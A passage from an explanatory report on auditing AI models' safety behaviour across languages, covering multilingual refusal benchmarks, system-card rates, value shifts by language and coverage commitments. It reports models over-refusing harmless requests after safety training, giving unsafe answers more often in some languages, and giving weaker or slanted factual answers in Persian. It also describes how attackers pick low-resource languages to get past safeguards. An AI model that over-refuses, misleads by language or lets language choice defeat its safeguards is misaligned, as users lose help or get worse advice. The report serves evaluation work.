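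If a developer reports closing a gap in Slovenian by adding Slovenian training data, an auditor should first check languages that were not in the new data. Miao and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 9B by leaving one language out of training and testing the model on it. Across five such languages, the average rate on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Korean improved from 10.2% to 1.9%, but Bengali only from 13.0% to 7.3%. The Bengali result is also less certain, because the judge, GPT-4o, matched a second safety classifier on only 67% of Bengali answers, compared with 97% of English ones.

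*How I Aligned Your Model* trained models on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages and tested them in up to 60. The models improved almost as much in languages outside the training set as in those in it. The study also measured side effects by testing the models on harmless requests worded much like the harmful ones and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Unsafe answers, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after | GSM8K score, before and after |
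|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

All three models became much safer, but Olmo also began refusing a fifth of the harmless requests. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels. An auditor who re-tested only harmful requests would have missed these new refusals.

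The harmless requests used to test for over-refusal should be in the repaired languages too. Miao and colleagues used XSTest, whose requests are in English, and found that Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 5.6%. This doesn't show how often the model now refuses harmless questions in Bengali.

Finally, the auditor needs new prompts. RefusEU keeps its training and test questions apart, but the same process produced both, so a low rate on the test may not carry over to questions that people write. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a repair for open models, acknowledges the same limit, since its held-out prompts come from the same benchmarks as the ones used to build the repair. *How I Aligned Your Model* goes further by training on one collection of requests and testing on a separate one, HarmBench.

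New wording matters as well as new topics. On one of that study's two test sets, all seven models compared gave unsafe answers more often to paraphrased requests than to the main versions, by up to 3.7 percentage points. Changing the details within a request had a larger effect than paraphrasing it. Testing only one version of each request missed about half of the requests that failed in at least one version. An auditor with a fixed budget might do better to test several versions of each request than to repeat the same wording. The number of requests also limits what a clean result can show. If a model answers 100 new Slovenian requests safely, its true unsafe-answer rate could still be about 3%.

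## Rules whose right answer depends on the place, and values that shift with the language

A behaviour specification covers much more than refusal. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for example, asks for warmth, caution and honesty. These values matter in ordinary conversations, such as requests for advice about a job or a quarrel with a friend. Such questions have no single right answer, so if a model answers differently in two languages, an auditor can't conclude from the difference alone that one answer is wrong.

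### Claude's values in 20 languages

The largest study of this kind is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. It used 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which users asked for something subjective, with roughly 5,000 for each of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) in each of the site's 20 most common languages. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*.

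An earlier Anthropic study had identified 3,307 values in Claude's answers, such as encouragement and accuracy. The researchers grouped these into 339 broader values and had Claude mark each one as present or absent in every conversation. They then used a statistical technique to find which values tend to appear together and condensed them into four scales.

| Scale | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
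| Deference or caution | Accommodating what the user wants | Guarding against risk and harm |
| Warmth or rigour | Positivity and care for the user | Accuracy and precision |
| Depth or brevity | Explaining in depth | Doing only what the user asked |
| Candour or execution | Drawing attention to uncertainty | Giving a polished, confident answer |

Speakers of different languages may ask about different things, but differences between languages remained after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

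| Language | How Claude's answers leaned |
|---|---|
| Arabic | Most deferential, among the warmest, brief, towards execution |
| Hindi | Among the warmest |
| Russian | Among the most rigorous |
| English | Most cautious, among the most rigorous, in depth, towards candour |
| Indonesian | Towards execution |

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude showed warmth through polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Languages differed more on the warmth and candour scales than on the other two.

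An average lean is a weak predictor of any one conversation. The four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. Leans can also be small, as in Anthropic's figures for differences between models. On the scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 towards deference by 0.14. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same.

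The scales are also relative, which matters most for the Indonesian result. Claude could mention its doubts almost as often in Indonesian as in English and still lean towards execution, because its answers put more emphasis on results. The study therefore does not show that Claude carries out requests in Indonesian without flagging its own uncertainty, which is how *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a commentary by a product manager who builds multilingual AI products, summarises the result.

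Because Claude did the labelling, some differences may come from how it reads each language. For example, it might count a routine courtesy as warmth in Arabic but not in English.

### Adaptation or a broken rule

These results may mean that Claude is adapting properly. Languages have different conversational norms, and a blunt answer that seems helpful in Russian might seem rude in Hindi. hilaryan argues that imposing English-style rigour on every language would itself be a bias. English is not a neutral standard, either. Claude was most cautious in English, and some of its warnings may have been unnecessary.

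The differences may instead be accidents of training, unrelated to what speakers of a language want from a model. Anthropic does not know what causes them, but suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data. Some languages may also have an unusually large share of professional writing in their training text.

Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who ask Claude to assess the same business plan and end up with different ideas of how good it is. The Week wrongly presents this as something the company observed. If it did happen, Claude might only have adapted its tone, or it might have withheld something the user needed to know. Suppose the plan has a flaw that would bankrupt the business. Claude could praise the idea in Hindi before explaining the flaw, but politeness would not excuse leaving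 the flaw out.

The same test works for the other scales. An answer's certainty should depend on the evidence, not on the language of the question. A model that omits a doubt that could change the user's decision therefore breaks an honesty rule in any language, though it can word the doubt differently. A warning about a dangerous combination of medicines should appear in Arabic if it appears in English. Length is mostly a matter of taste, unless the shorter answer leaves out something important.

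Anthropic's study can't show which of these happened, because the conversations differed between languages. An auditor could find out by writing 50 business plans, each with one serious flaw, and having native speakers translate them into Hindi and Russian. Readers would record whether each of Claude's answers identified the flaw and rate its tone separately. If Claude found the flaw equally often in both languages, a difference in tone would look like adaptation. If it found the flaw in 45 of the Russian plans but only 35 of the Hindi ones, Hindi speakers would be getting worse advice.

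Even then, the auditor would have little written guidance for judging the tone. Anthropic notes that its constitution doesn't specify how Claude's values should vary by language, and that deciding this would mean weighing the views of each language's speakers. hilaryan goes further and argues that people who live in the affected markets should help design and approve such decisions.

### *The Waste Land* in Canada

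Sometimes the content of the answer should change too. In the government institutes' joint test, one prompt was meant to check whether a model would help someone misuse T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute evaluated the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants living in Canada. Vij and colleagues report that Canadian copyright in Eliot's work expired on 1 January 2016, 50 years after the year of his death. The prompt therefore no longer described a copyright violation for a user in Canada.

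A poem whose author died in 1965 is out of copyright in Canada. In the United Kingdom, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so the same poem is protected until the end of 2035. If a model helps a user in Toronto copy the poem, it has not broken a rule against infringing copyright, and if it refuses because of copyright, that is over-refusal. The right answer is different for a user in London, even if both users write in English.

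Language is a poor guide to which law applies. About 90% of native Cantonese speakers live in south and south-east China, but there are also communities in South-East Asia, North America, western Europe and Australia. A test that labels each prompt only as "Cantonese" does not give enough information to determine the right answer. Canada's institute also found that the model judge failed to take the regional context into account.

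### Separating the language from the setting

Translating a request changes its language, while transcreation can also change its setting. If both change at once and the model behaves differently, either change could be responsible. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by testing requests in English and Korean, with American and South Korean settings. The benchmark is a collaboration between Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute.

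The dataset has 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Of these, 565 do not depend on a particular country, so they appear only in English and Korean. The other 670 mention specific institutions, people or places, and appear in four versions. Native Korean speakers translated the requests and replaced American references with comparable Korean ones, without using AI tools. Each harmful request also has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic.

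For each answer, a panel of three model judges checked a list of up to seven kinds of harmful content specific to that request. More dangerous content counted for more. The resulting score runs from 0, for a refusal or a harmless answer, to 100, for an answer with everything on the list. A hypothetical set of average scores shows why all four versions are useful:

| Setting | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
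| American | 40 | 30 |
| South Korean | 34 | 28 |

A study that only translated the requests would compare 40 with 30 and find a drop of 10 points. A study that also changed the setting would compare 40 with 28 and find a drop of 12, but could not separate the effect of language from that of setting. All four scores show that switching to Korean lowers the score by 10 points in the American setting but only 6 in the South Korean one. The two effects overlap, so adding them would give the wrong total.

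Across the 14 models that Lee and colleagues tested, switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, and switching to a South Korean setting lowered it by about 4. On tasks not tied to a country, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean. The two effects clearly overlapped only in K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, both developed in South Korea. In both models, the effect of language was 7 to 8 points smaller in the South Korean setting.

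The lower scores in Korean may partly reflect over-refusal rather than better recognition of harm, since the models also refused more of the harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many. But when Lee and colleagues excluded refusals, 12 models still gave less harmful content in Korean. This could mean that the models were more careful, or that their Korean answers were less detailed and less useful.

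The wording of the requests also mattered. Red-teamers had refined the original requests against models built mainly for American users, and translation may have made them less effective. When the researchers used short, plain requests instead, the models complied only 9.6% of the time on average, and the overall difference between languages nearly disappeared. But five closed models complied less often in Korean, by an average of 4.5 percentage points, while five open models complied more often, by an average of 6.0 points, so the two groups largely offset each other. These figures measure how often the models complied, not how harmful their answers were, so they can't be compared directly with the 10-point drop.

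The result for closed models resembles Zhang and colleagues' finding that some models do worst in English. Open models show the older pattern of weaker safety outside English when given plain requests. An auditor who used only the refined requests would have concluded that Korean was safer for both groups.

Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that two other Korean benchmarks, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, found more harmful answers when requests were adapted to Korea. They attribute part of the conflict with KSAFE-MM to its use of images and of new requests on topics sensitive in Korea. Replacing an American agency with a Korean one tests whether a rule holds in a new setting, but it does not test harms that have no American equivalent. A low score on ROK-FORTRESS therefore does not rule out failures on such harms.

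### Persian answers about the war in Iran

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 about antisemitism and the Iran war in English and Persian, changing only the language. It ran the test in March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. ADL's *Lost in Translation* reports that all four models were less likely to name and reject antisemitism when asked in Persian than in English.

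The report gives no rates, so its evidence is examples and the researchers' reading of the answers. It says it collected 800 answers by asking eight prompts ten times per model in each language, but that would give only 640. An appendix quotes answers to a "Prompt 10", so there may have been ten prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker checked only a random sample of 20 and some key quotations. ADL acknowledges that translation errors could have made some answers look weaker than they were.

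ADL separates gaps in knowledge from gaps in interpretation. The knowledge gaps are easy to judge, because no cultural norm justifies telling Persian speakers that a war has not begun when it has. English answers described the war and gave American casualties, while some Persian answers discussed it as something that might happen. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, and its Persian answers contained none. These gaps may exist because the chatbots searched the web less often when the question was in Persian, but ADL did not test this.

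Differences in interpretation are harder to judge. One prompt asked whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". In English, Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope. In Persian, it usually discussed national interests and rarely mentioned antisemitism. Persian has a common adjective with this meaning, which speakers know is derogatory. ADL suggests that the models learned from text in which people use the word more often than they criticise it. ADL also says that it applied a Western framework, and that reasonable people will disagree about where a cultural norm becomes a harmful trope.

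An auditor might accept a Persian answer that avoids the insult without explaining its history. Gemini came close to this in one answer, which said the word described bad moral qualities and proposed discussing the countries' interests instead. Grok's answers to another prompt are harder to defend because they differ on the facts, not just in politeness. Asked whether Donald Trump was a puppet for the Jews in the war, Grok replied in English that there was no credible evidence for this. In Persian, one answer said he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense", which leaves room for the claim to be partly true.

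### Governments' influence on training text

ADL's explanation raises a wider problem with defending a difference as adaptation to local norms. A model learns from the text that exists in a language, which may not represent the language's speakers, especially where the government controls the press. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in China and 37 other countries.

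Researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and removed the labels. Nine research assistants then chose which answer in each pair was more favourable to China's government. They picked the one originally given in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On questions that were not about China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance.

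To look for a cause, the researchers searched a large public training set for text that matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on more of the scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its Chinese answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Such text can therefore shift a model's answers, but the experiment doesn't measure how much it affected commercial models, whose training data is secret.

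In the 37 countries other than China, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English when the press was less free. This result is a correlation, and the commercial models in the original study are now old. But Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries and found the same pattern.

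A more favourable answer is not always less accurate, and English text has its own slants. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy, it answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy. An auditor could reasonably accept either answer, but would have trouble justifying a choice that depends on the language of the question.

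### Writing a rule that an auditor can test

A developer could avoid many of these disputes by stating in each rule what must stay constant, what may depend on the user's location, and what may depend on the language. For some of the cases above, the division might look like this:

| Rule | Constant everywhere | May depend on the place | May depend on the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Do not help users infringe it | Whether a work is protected | How directly the model declines |
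| Uncertainty | Mention doubts that could change a decision | Which local facts are in doubt | How the model words the doubt |
| Feedback | Identify serious flaws | Local laws and market conditions | Politeness, praise and humour |
| Insults against groups | Do not endorse them | Which examples need local context | Whether to comment on a common word |
| Political questions | Give the same facts and note the same disputes | Which institutions are relevant | Names and customary terms |

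The auditor can then change one thing at a time, as Lee and colleagues did. If the user's location stays the same and only the language changes, the model should reach the same verdict. If the language stays the same and the location changes, the verdict may change only where the rule allows it. For a request to copy *The Waste Land*, the right verdicts would be:

| User's location | Request in English | Request in Cantonese |
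|---|---|---|
| Canada | Help | Help |
| United Kingdom | Treat as protected | Treat as protected |

The model's verdicts should be the same within each row but differ between the two rows, because the law differs. If the user has not mentioned a location, the model could ask for one or state which country's law it is assuming. The rule should specify what to do in this case, because otherwise a model might guess the country from the language.

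The rule also has to state which local conditions count. A developer may want its model to follow each country's copyright term but not to repeat each government's account of its own record. For every permitted difference, the developer could record the reason, the date and the local experts who approved it, so that an auditor can check whether it is still valid. Everything else would be expected to stay the same across languages, so the developer would have to justify an unexpected difference between Hindi and Russian before calling it cultural adaptation.

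## Whose languages developers and benchmarks cover

Developers also have to decide which languages to test a rule in and how much of the result to publish. The main source for this information is the system card, a document that a developer releases with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, gives a fairly detailed account. Anthropic tested the model on harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

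| Fable 5.1, all seven languages together | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmless answer | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |

The API is the service that other companies use to build Claude into their products, and claude.ai is Anthropic's own chatbot. The chatbot adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that include safety guidance. The harmless-response rate in the first row is 100% minus the unsafe-answer rate, so the model gave unsafe answers to 5.33% of the harmful requests without the system prompt and 0.47% with it. The card does not give either rate for any single language.

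### What a pooled rate can hide

Very different results can produce the same pooled rate. If each language has the same number of requests, all three of these invented patterns average about 94.7%:

| Pattern | Harmless-response rates |
|---|---|
| No gap | 94.7% in all seven languages |
| English ahead | 99% in English, 94% in the other six |
| One weak language | 99% in six languages, 69% in the seventh |

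This is only arithmetic, and nothing in the card suggests that any language is at 69%. Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical detail, such as how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many of those it marked as failures discouraged drug use.

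Even if topic explains the failures, drug failures could still be more common in some languages than in others. Even an extreme difference would barely change the pooled rate. If the 112 combinations of policy area and language had equal weight, a model could go from answering every Korean drug request safely to answering none safely, and its pooled rate would fall by only 0.9 percentage points.

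Anthropic's earlier results show this dilution. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the rate of harmless responses on illegal drugs rose by about ten points compared with Opus 4.7, while the overall rate rose only from 97.43% to 97.98%. A ten-point change in one of seven languages would move the average by 1.4 points, which is slightly easier to see, but readers couldn't tell which language had changed.

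A pooled rate does limit how bad the worst language can be. If all the unsafe answers were in one language, then:

highest possible unsafe-answer rate in one language = number of languages × pooled unsafe-answer rate

For Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, this is 7 × 5.33%, or about 37%, which is too high to be reassuring. On claude.ai it is 7 × 0.47%, or about 3.3%, so the chatbot's instructions must have worked reasonably well in all seven languages on these requests.

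The formula assumes equal weight for each language. Anthropic's February 2026 figures support this, since the overall rates for four models match the simple averages of their seven language rates to two decimal places. The later cards probably use the same weighting, since they cover the same seven languages.

Anthropic probably didn't pool the languages for lack of data. It gives a margin of error of 0.73 points for Fable 5.1's rate without a system prompt. If the seven languages contributed equally and independently, the margin for each would be about √7 times as wide, or 1.9 points. Separate results could therefore show whether one language was ten points behind, though they couldn't rank languages a point apart.

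### The last card with rates by language

Anthropic has published such rates before. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, released in 2025 for Opus 4.1, covered only English in these tests. By the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the tests covered all seven languages, including Hindi, the newest addition, and the model's card gave a rate for each. The table converts the Opus 4.6 card's harmless-response rates into unsafe-answer rates and compares Opus 4.6 with the older Sonnet 4.5.

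| Language | Unsafe answers, Sonnet 4.5 | Unsafe answers, Opus 4.6 | Harmless requests refused, Sonnet 4.5 | Harmless requests refused, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.40% | 0.89% | 0.04% | 0.37% |
| Russian | 1.96% | 0.39% | 0.06% | 0.35% |
| Mandarin | 2.66% | 0.36% | 0.14% | 0.56% |
| French | 1.54% | 0.28% | 0.09% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 2.91% | 0.28% | 0.08% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 2.08% | 0.22% | 0.13% | 1.06% |
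| Arabic | 1.81% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1.09% |

Sonnet 4.5 was safest in English and gave unsafe answers about twice as often in Korean. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were least safe in English. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of reversal, mainly in Grok models, so it appears in models from more than one developer and with different sets of requests. The differences are much smaller in the Claude models. Opus 4.6 gave unsafe answers to about nine in every thousand harmful requests in English and one in every thousand in Arabic, and Anthropic describes the differences between languages as minimal.

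The last column suggests that English came out worst because Opus 4.6 is less cautious in it. The model gave the fewest unsafe answers in Arabic and Hindi, where it also refused the most harmless requests, and the order of the other languages is nearly the same on both measures. We would expect this if the model were more cautious in some languages, rather than better at recognising harm in them. Anthropic similarly concludes that the balance of caution on sensitive but harmless topics differs slightly between languages. Opus 4.6's pooled rates, 99.64% harmless responses and 0.68% over-refusal, do not show these differences.

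For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also ran a harder test of 140,000 machine-written requests, but only in English. Half of the requests were harmless but came with long justifications or academic framing. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of these, compared with 0.04% of the harmless English requests in the standard test. The standard test had therefore missed a weakness in English, and it could have missed the same weakness in the other six languages. Anthropic later retired the harder test because newer models scored close to the maximum.

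In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reorganised its results by type of risk and gave only pooled rates for the seven languages.

| Model | Languages in the standard test | Rates by language |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 (2025) | English | Only one language |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Seven | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 (2026) | Seven | No |
| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Seven | No |

Anthropic changed its test between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1, so the drop from 99.64% to 94.67% does not show that Claude became less safe. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced the model that grades the answers, and the new judge catches moderate violations that the old one may have passed. Anthropic has also updated the requests. The stricter judge might have found gaps between languages that the old one missed, which makes the loss of the rates for each language more unfortunate.

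Results for particular topics are also pooled across languages. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that, without a system prompt, 99.28% of answers to risky requests about suicide and self-harm were harmless, as were 96.89% of answers to those about disordered eating. By the formula above, the unsafe-answer rate in the worst language could be as high as 5% for suicide and self-harm and 22% for disordered eating. Someone deciding whether to use the model in a Hindi or Arabic mental health service would want the actual rates for that language.

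The gap in language coverage is bigger for longer conversations. Opus 5's card specifies that its single-request results include all the tested languages, but it does not name any languages for the conversations. Single requests are a poor guide to how the model handles long exchanges, since without a system prompt it behaved appropriately throughout only 69% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The conversation tests are also small. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic generated ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios about influence operations. If those 160 conversations were divided among seven languages, each would get about 23, too few to measure a moderate difference between languages.

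Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), which summarises the cards for general readers, breaks down selected results by topic and by whether the model had a system prompt. Some of its tests are harder to extend to other languages than a test of refusals. Anthropic measures political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as a healthcare request written from a Democratic and then a Republican point of view. Translating that pair into Korean would show how the model discusses American politics in Korean, but little about how it treats South Korean parties.

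Other developers have also published rates pooled across languages, as xAI did for Grok 4.1. Anthropic's February card shows that a developer can publish a table of results by language without revealing any test requests.

### Fifteen languages for knowledge, seven for safety

Anthropic publishes more detail about what its models know in each language. Its developer page *Multilingual support* gives scores in 15 languages for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and three cheaper models. The scores are from Global-MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge that Krasnodębska and colleagues used, and each is a percentage of the same model's score in English.

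| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | In the Fable 5.1 safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.6% | Yes |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.6% | Yes |
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.1% | No |
| Indonesian | 99.4% | 99.1% | 97.1% | No |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 98.6% | 95.4% | No |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 98.3% | 94.0% | No |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 96.3% | 87.0% | No |

Nine of the 15 languages were not in the safety test for Fable 5.1. The other four are Portuguese, Italian, German and Japanese. Russian is the only language in the safety test without a score on this page.

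The high scores in Yoruba and Swahili would make the rate of unsafe answers in those languages easier to interpret and more important to know. Anyanwu and colleagues found that several older models gave few harmful answers in Yoruba because they did not understand the requests. A model that scores 98.5% as well in Yoruba as in English probably understands most of what a Yoruba speaker asks, including requests for harmful help, so incomprehension would no longer keep its unsafe-answer rate down. Haiku 5.5, at 87%, may still misunderstand more often.

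These scores may overstate how well the models handle ordinary messages. Anthropic ran the test at the highest effort setting, and answering a multiple-choice question takes less skill than writing a useful reply. Global-MMLU also extends an older English test. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if the English version of a test has leaked into training data, a model may also have an advantage on the translations. The model could partly recall answers it learned in English.

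Anthropic advises developers to submit text in a language's native script instead of transliterating it. Many users will not do this, as the Indian health messages showed. If a card lists "Hindi" without naming the script, readers cannot tell whether the test covered Hindi in Latin letters.

### Speakers, users and the choice of languages

The seven languages in Anthropic's safety test are all widely used, but they are not the seven with the most speakers. The list includes Korean but not Bengali, which has several times as many speakers, or Spanish, the second most common language on the web. Anthropic says it added Hindi as the most spoken Indic language, but a good result in Hindi does not show that a model is safe in Bengali, which was ChatGPT's worst language on MultiJail and Grok's safest.

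Anthropic has better information about its own users. Its July 2026 study of Claude's values used conversations in the 20 most common languages on claude.ai. The safety test covers at most seven of those, so it leaves out at least 13 languages that the company knows its customers use regularly. But choosing test languages by current use can exclude languages that a model handles poorly, because few people will use the model in them.

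The seven languages on the list use six scripts but belong to fewer language families, since English, French, Russian and Hindi are all Indo-European. The list includes no Niger-Congo language, such as Swahili, although Welo Data found some of the highest odds of unsafe answers in that family.

Public test sets fill some of these gaps, but the languages they cover overlap. AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark that supplied many of the prompts for the government institutes' joint exercise, covers 12 kinds of harm in three languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese.

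| Test | Languages |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety test | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian |
| AILuminate | Chinese, English, French |
| MultiJail | Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai, Vietnamese |
| Joint government exercise | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu |

The four lists have 30 entries in total but cover only 18 languages. English and Mandarin Chinese are on all four lists, while Spanish, Portuguese, German, Indonesian and Yoruba are on none. A developer that used all four tests could therefore still know nothing about how its model behaves in Spanish. Other tests cover some of the missing languages, such as RefusEU for Spanish and AfriGuard for African languages.

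According to the Forum, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the more than 7,000 languages spoken worldwide. Even 20 languages is less than 0.3% of the total. That percentage understates coverage for most people, because a few languages account for a large share of the world's speakers. It is more relevant to misuse, since someone looking for a weakness can try languages that few people speak.

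Most of these benchmarks also start from English requests. Researchers can instead ask people to look for failures in their own languages, as Singapore did in a red-teaming challenge that the Forum describes. More than 350 participants from nine Asian countries tested models for bias in regional languages and elicited over 1,000 stereotypes. This approach can find harms that no English test set contains, but the results are less suited to measuring gaps between languages because each group writes its own requests.

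### Three tiers of coverage

Nobody can test every language thoroughly. In its July 2026 brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks, the Forum suggests dividing languages into three tiers:

| Tier | Languages | What developers would provide |
|---|---|---|
| First | A high-priority set, chosen by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of families and scripts, and available resources | Full capability |
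| Second | Additional languages | Basic capability |
| Third | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety floor and targeted research |

These tiers differ from researchers' resource tiers. A language with little training text could be in the first tier if it had many speakers or if a group likely to misuse the model spoke it. The brief does not name the languages in each tier or define the safety floor, so two developers could both follow it and test very different things.

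The Forum wants wider coverage for adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to get around a model's safeguards. Its reason is that an attacker can use any language, even one that few ordinary users choose. Yong, Menghini and Bach had made the same point in 2023. A small example shows why ordinary use and deliberate misuse call for different measures:

| Language | Share of users | Unsafe-answer rate |
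|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% |
| B | 9% | 3% |
| C | 1% | 30% |

The unsafe-answer rate weighted by users is about 1.5%, which fairly summarizes what ordinary users would encounter if they all made similar requests. The simple average of the three languages, the kind of figure Anthropic reports, is 11.3%. An attacker can choose language C and succeed 30% of the time. A developer that tested only A and B because they cover 99% of users could estimate the user-weighted rate well but would not know the rate in C.

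Developers can run adversarial tests in many languages without running a long test in each. If a model's true unsafe-answer rate in a language is 30%, the chance that 20 varied requests produce no unsafe answer is less than one in a thousand. At a rate of 5%, it is about 36%. A developer could therefore use short tests to find languages with large failures and reserve longer tests for measuring smaller gaps. Someone would still have to check whether the model understood the requests.

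For the most dangerous subjects, the Forum lists several more obstacles to wider coverage. Reviewers need to know both the language and the science, and few people do. Test requests can contain sensitive technical details, which might leak through a translator or an online translation service. Export controls can limit who may read them and in which country. These obstacles may help explain why public tests on such subjects are concentrated in English.

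The tests may also need to change. For weapons and cyberattacks, the Forum wants developers to measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The same answer could provide little uplift to someone who can find the information by searching in English, but much more to someone who reads only a language with few technical sources. The Forum therefore recommends measuring what people can find by searching in each language and comparing the model's help with that.

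An AI product usually has several layers of protection, so when safety is worse outside English, the cause could be the model, the filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs, or both. The Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Anthropic's two rates for Fable 5.1 isolate the effect of the system prompt, but neither includes the additional safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, that the company uses in its products. The rates therefore don't show whether those safeguards work as well in Hindi as in English.

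The Forum says developers should publish results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant, instead of one overall score. It also recommends separating types of harm and showing how often reviewers disagreed. Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, published the pooled rates for Fable 5.1 about two months after the brief. This does not strictly contradict the advice, which concerns a narrower set of risks than Anthropic's 16 policy areas. But the reason for the advice also applies to those areas, since an average can hide poor results in one language in any of them.

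### The New Delhi commitments and legal duties

Governments have begun to ask for wider coverage, but without much force. At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, leading international developers and Indian AI companies joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are voluntary agreements announced by the Indian government (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

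The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments have two parts. The first is to study how people use AI, so that governments have evidence about its effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The second is "strengthening multilingual and use-case evaluations", as India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw put it in The Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum summarises this second commitment as recognising a need for better multilingual capabilities and for evaluations in under-represented languages and cultural contexts.

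Neither description includes a minimum number of languages, a standard that models must meet or a duty to publish results. Both also allow evaluations that have little to do with safety. Vaishnaw emphasised that AI systems should function effectively, and a developer could reasonably present scores on knowledge tests in Bengali and Yoruba as progress towards that goal. Those scores would not show whether the model refuses to help with a crime in either language.

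The first commitment could also help with safety testing. If developers published how much people use their models in each language, outsiders could compare those figures with the languages that safety tests cover. At present they have to rely on numbers of speakers, which are a poor guide to who uses a particular model.

Binding rules do not seem to have led developers to report safety results by language either. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules that its compliance framework covers. The California act requires developers to state which languages a new frontier model supports, a much weaker duty than testing the model's safety in each one. In the card, Anthropic describes Claude as multilingual and warns that the quality of its output varies by language. But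 Anthropic gives only pooled safety rates, which suggests that it does not read either set of rules as requiring a rate for each language.

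## What it costs to audit forty rules in thirty languages

None of the system cards described above gives a separate result for each rule in each language. To get those results, an auditor might pick 40 rules from a behaviour specification, write 50 English prompts for each, translate the prompts into 29 other languages, and collect five answers to every prompt.

| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
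| English prompts | 40 × 50 | 2,000 |
| Translated prompts | 2,000 × 29 | 58,000 |
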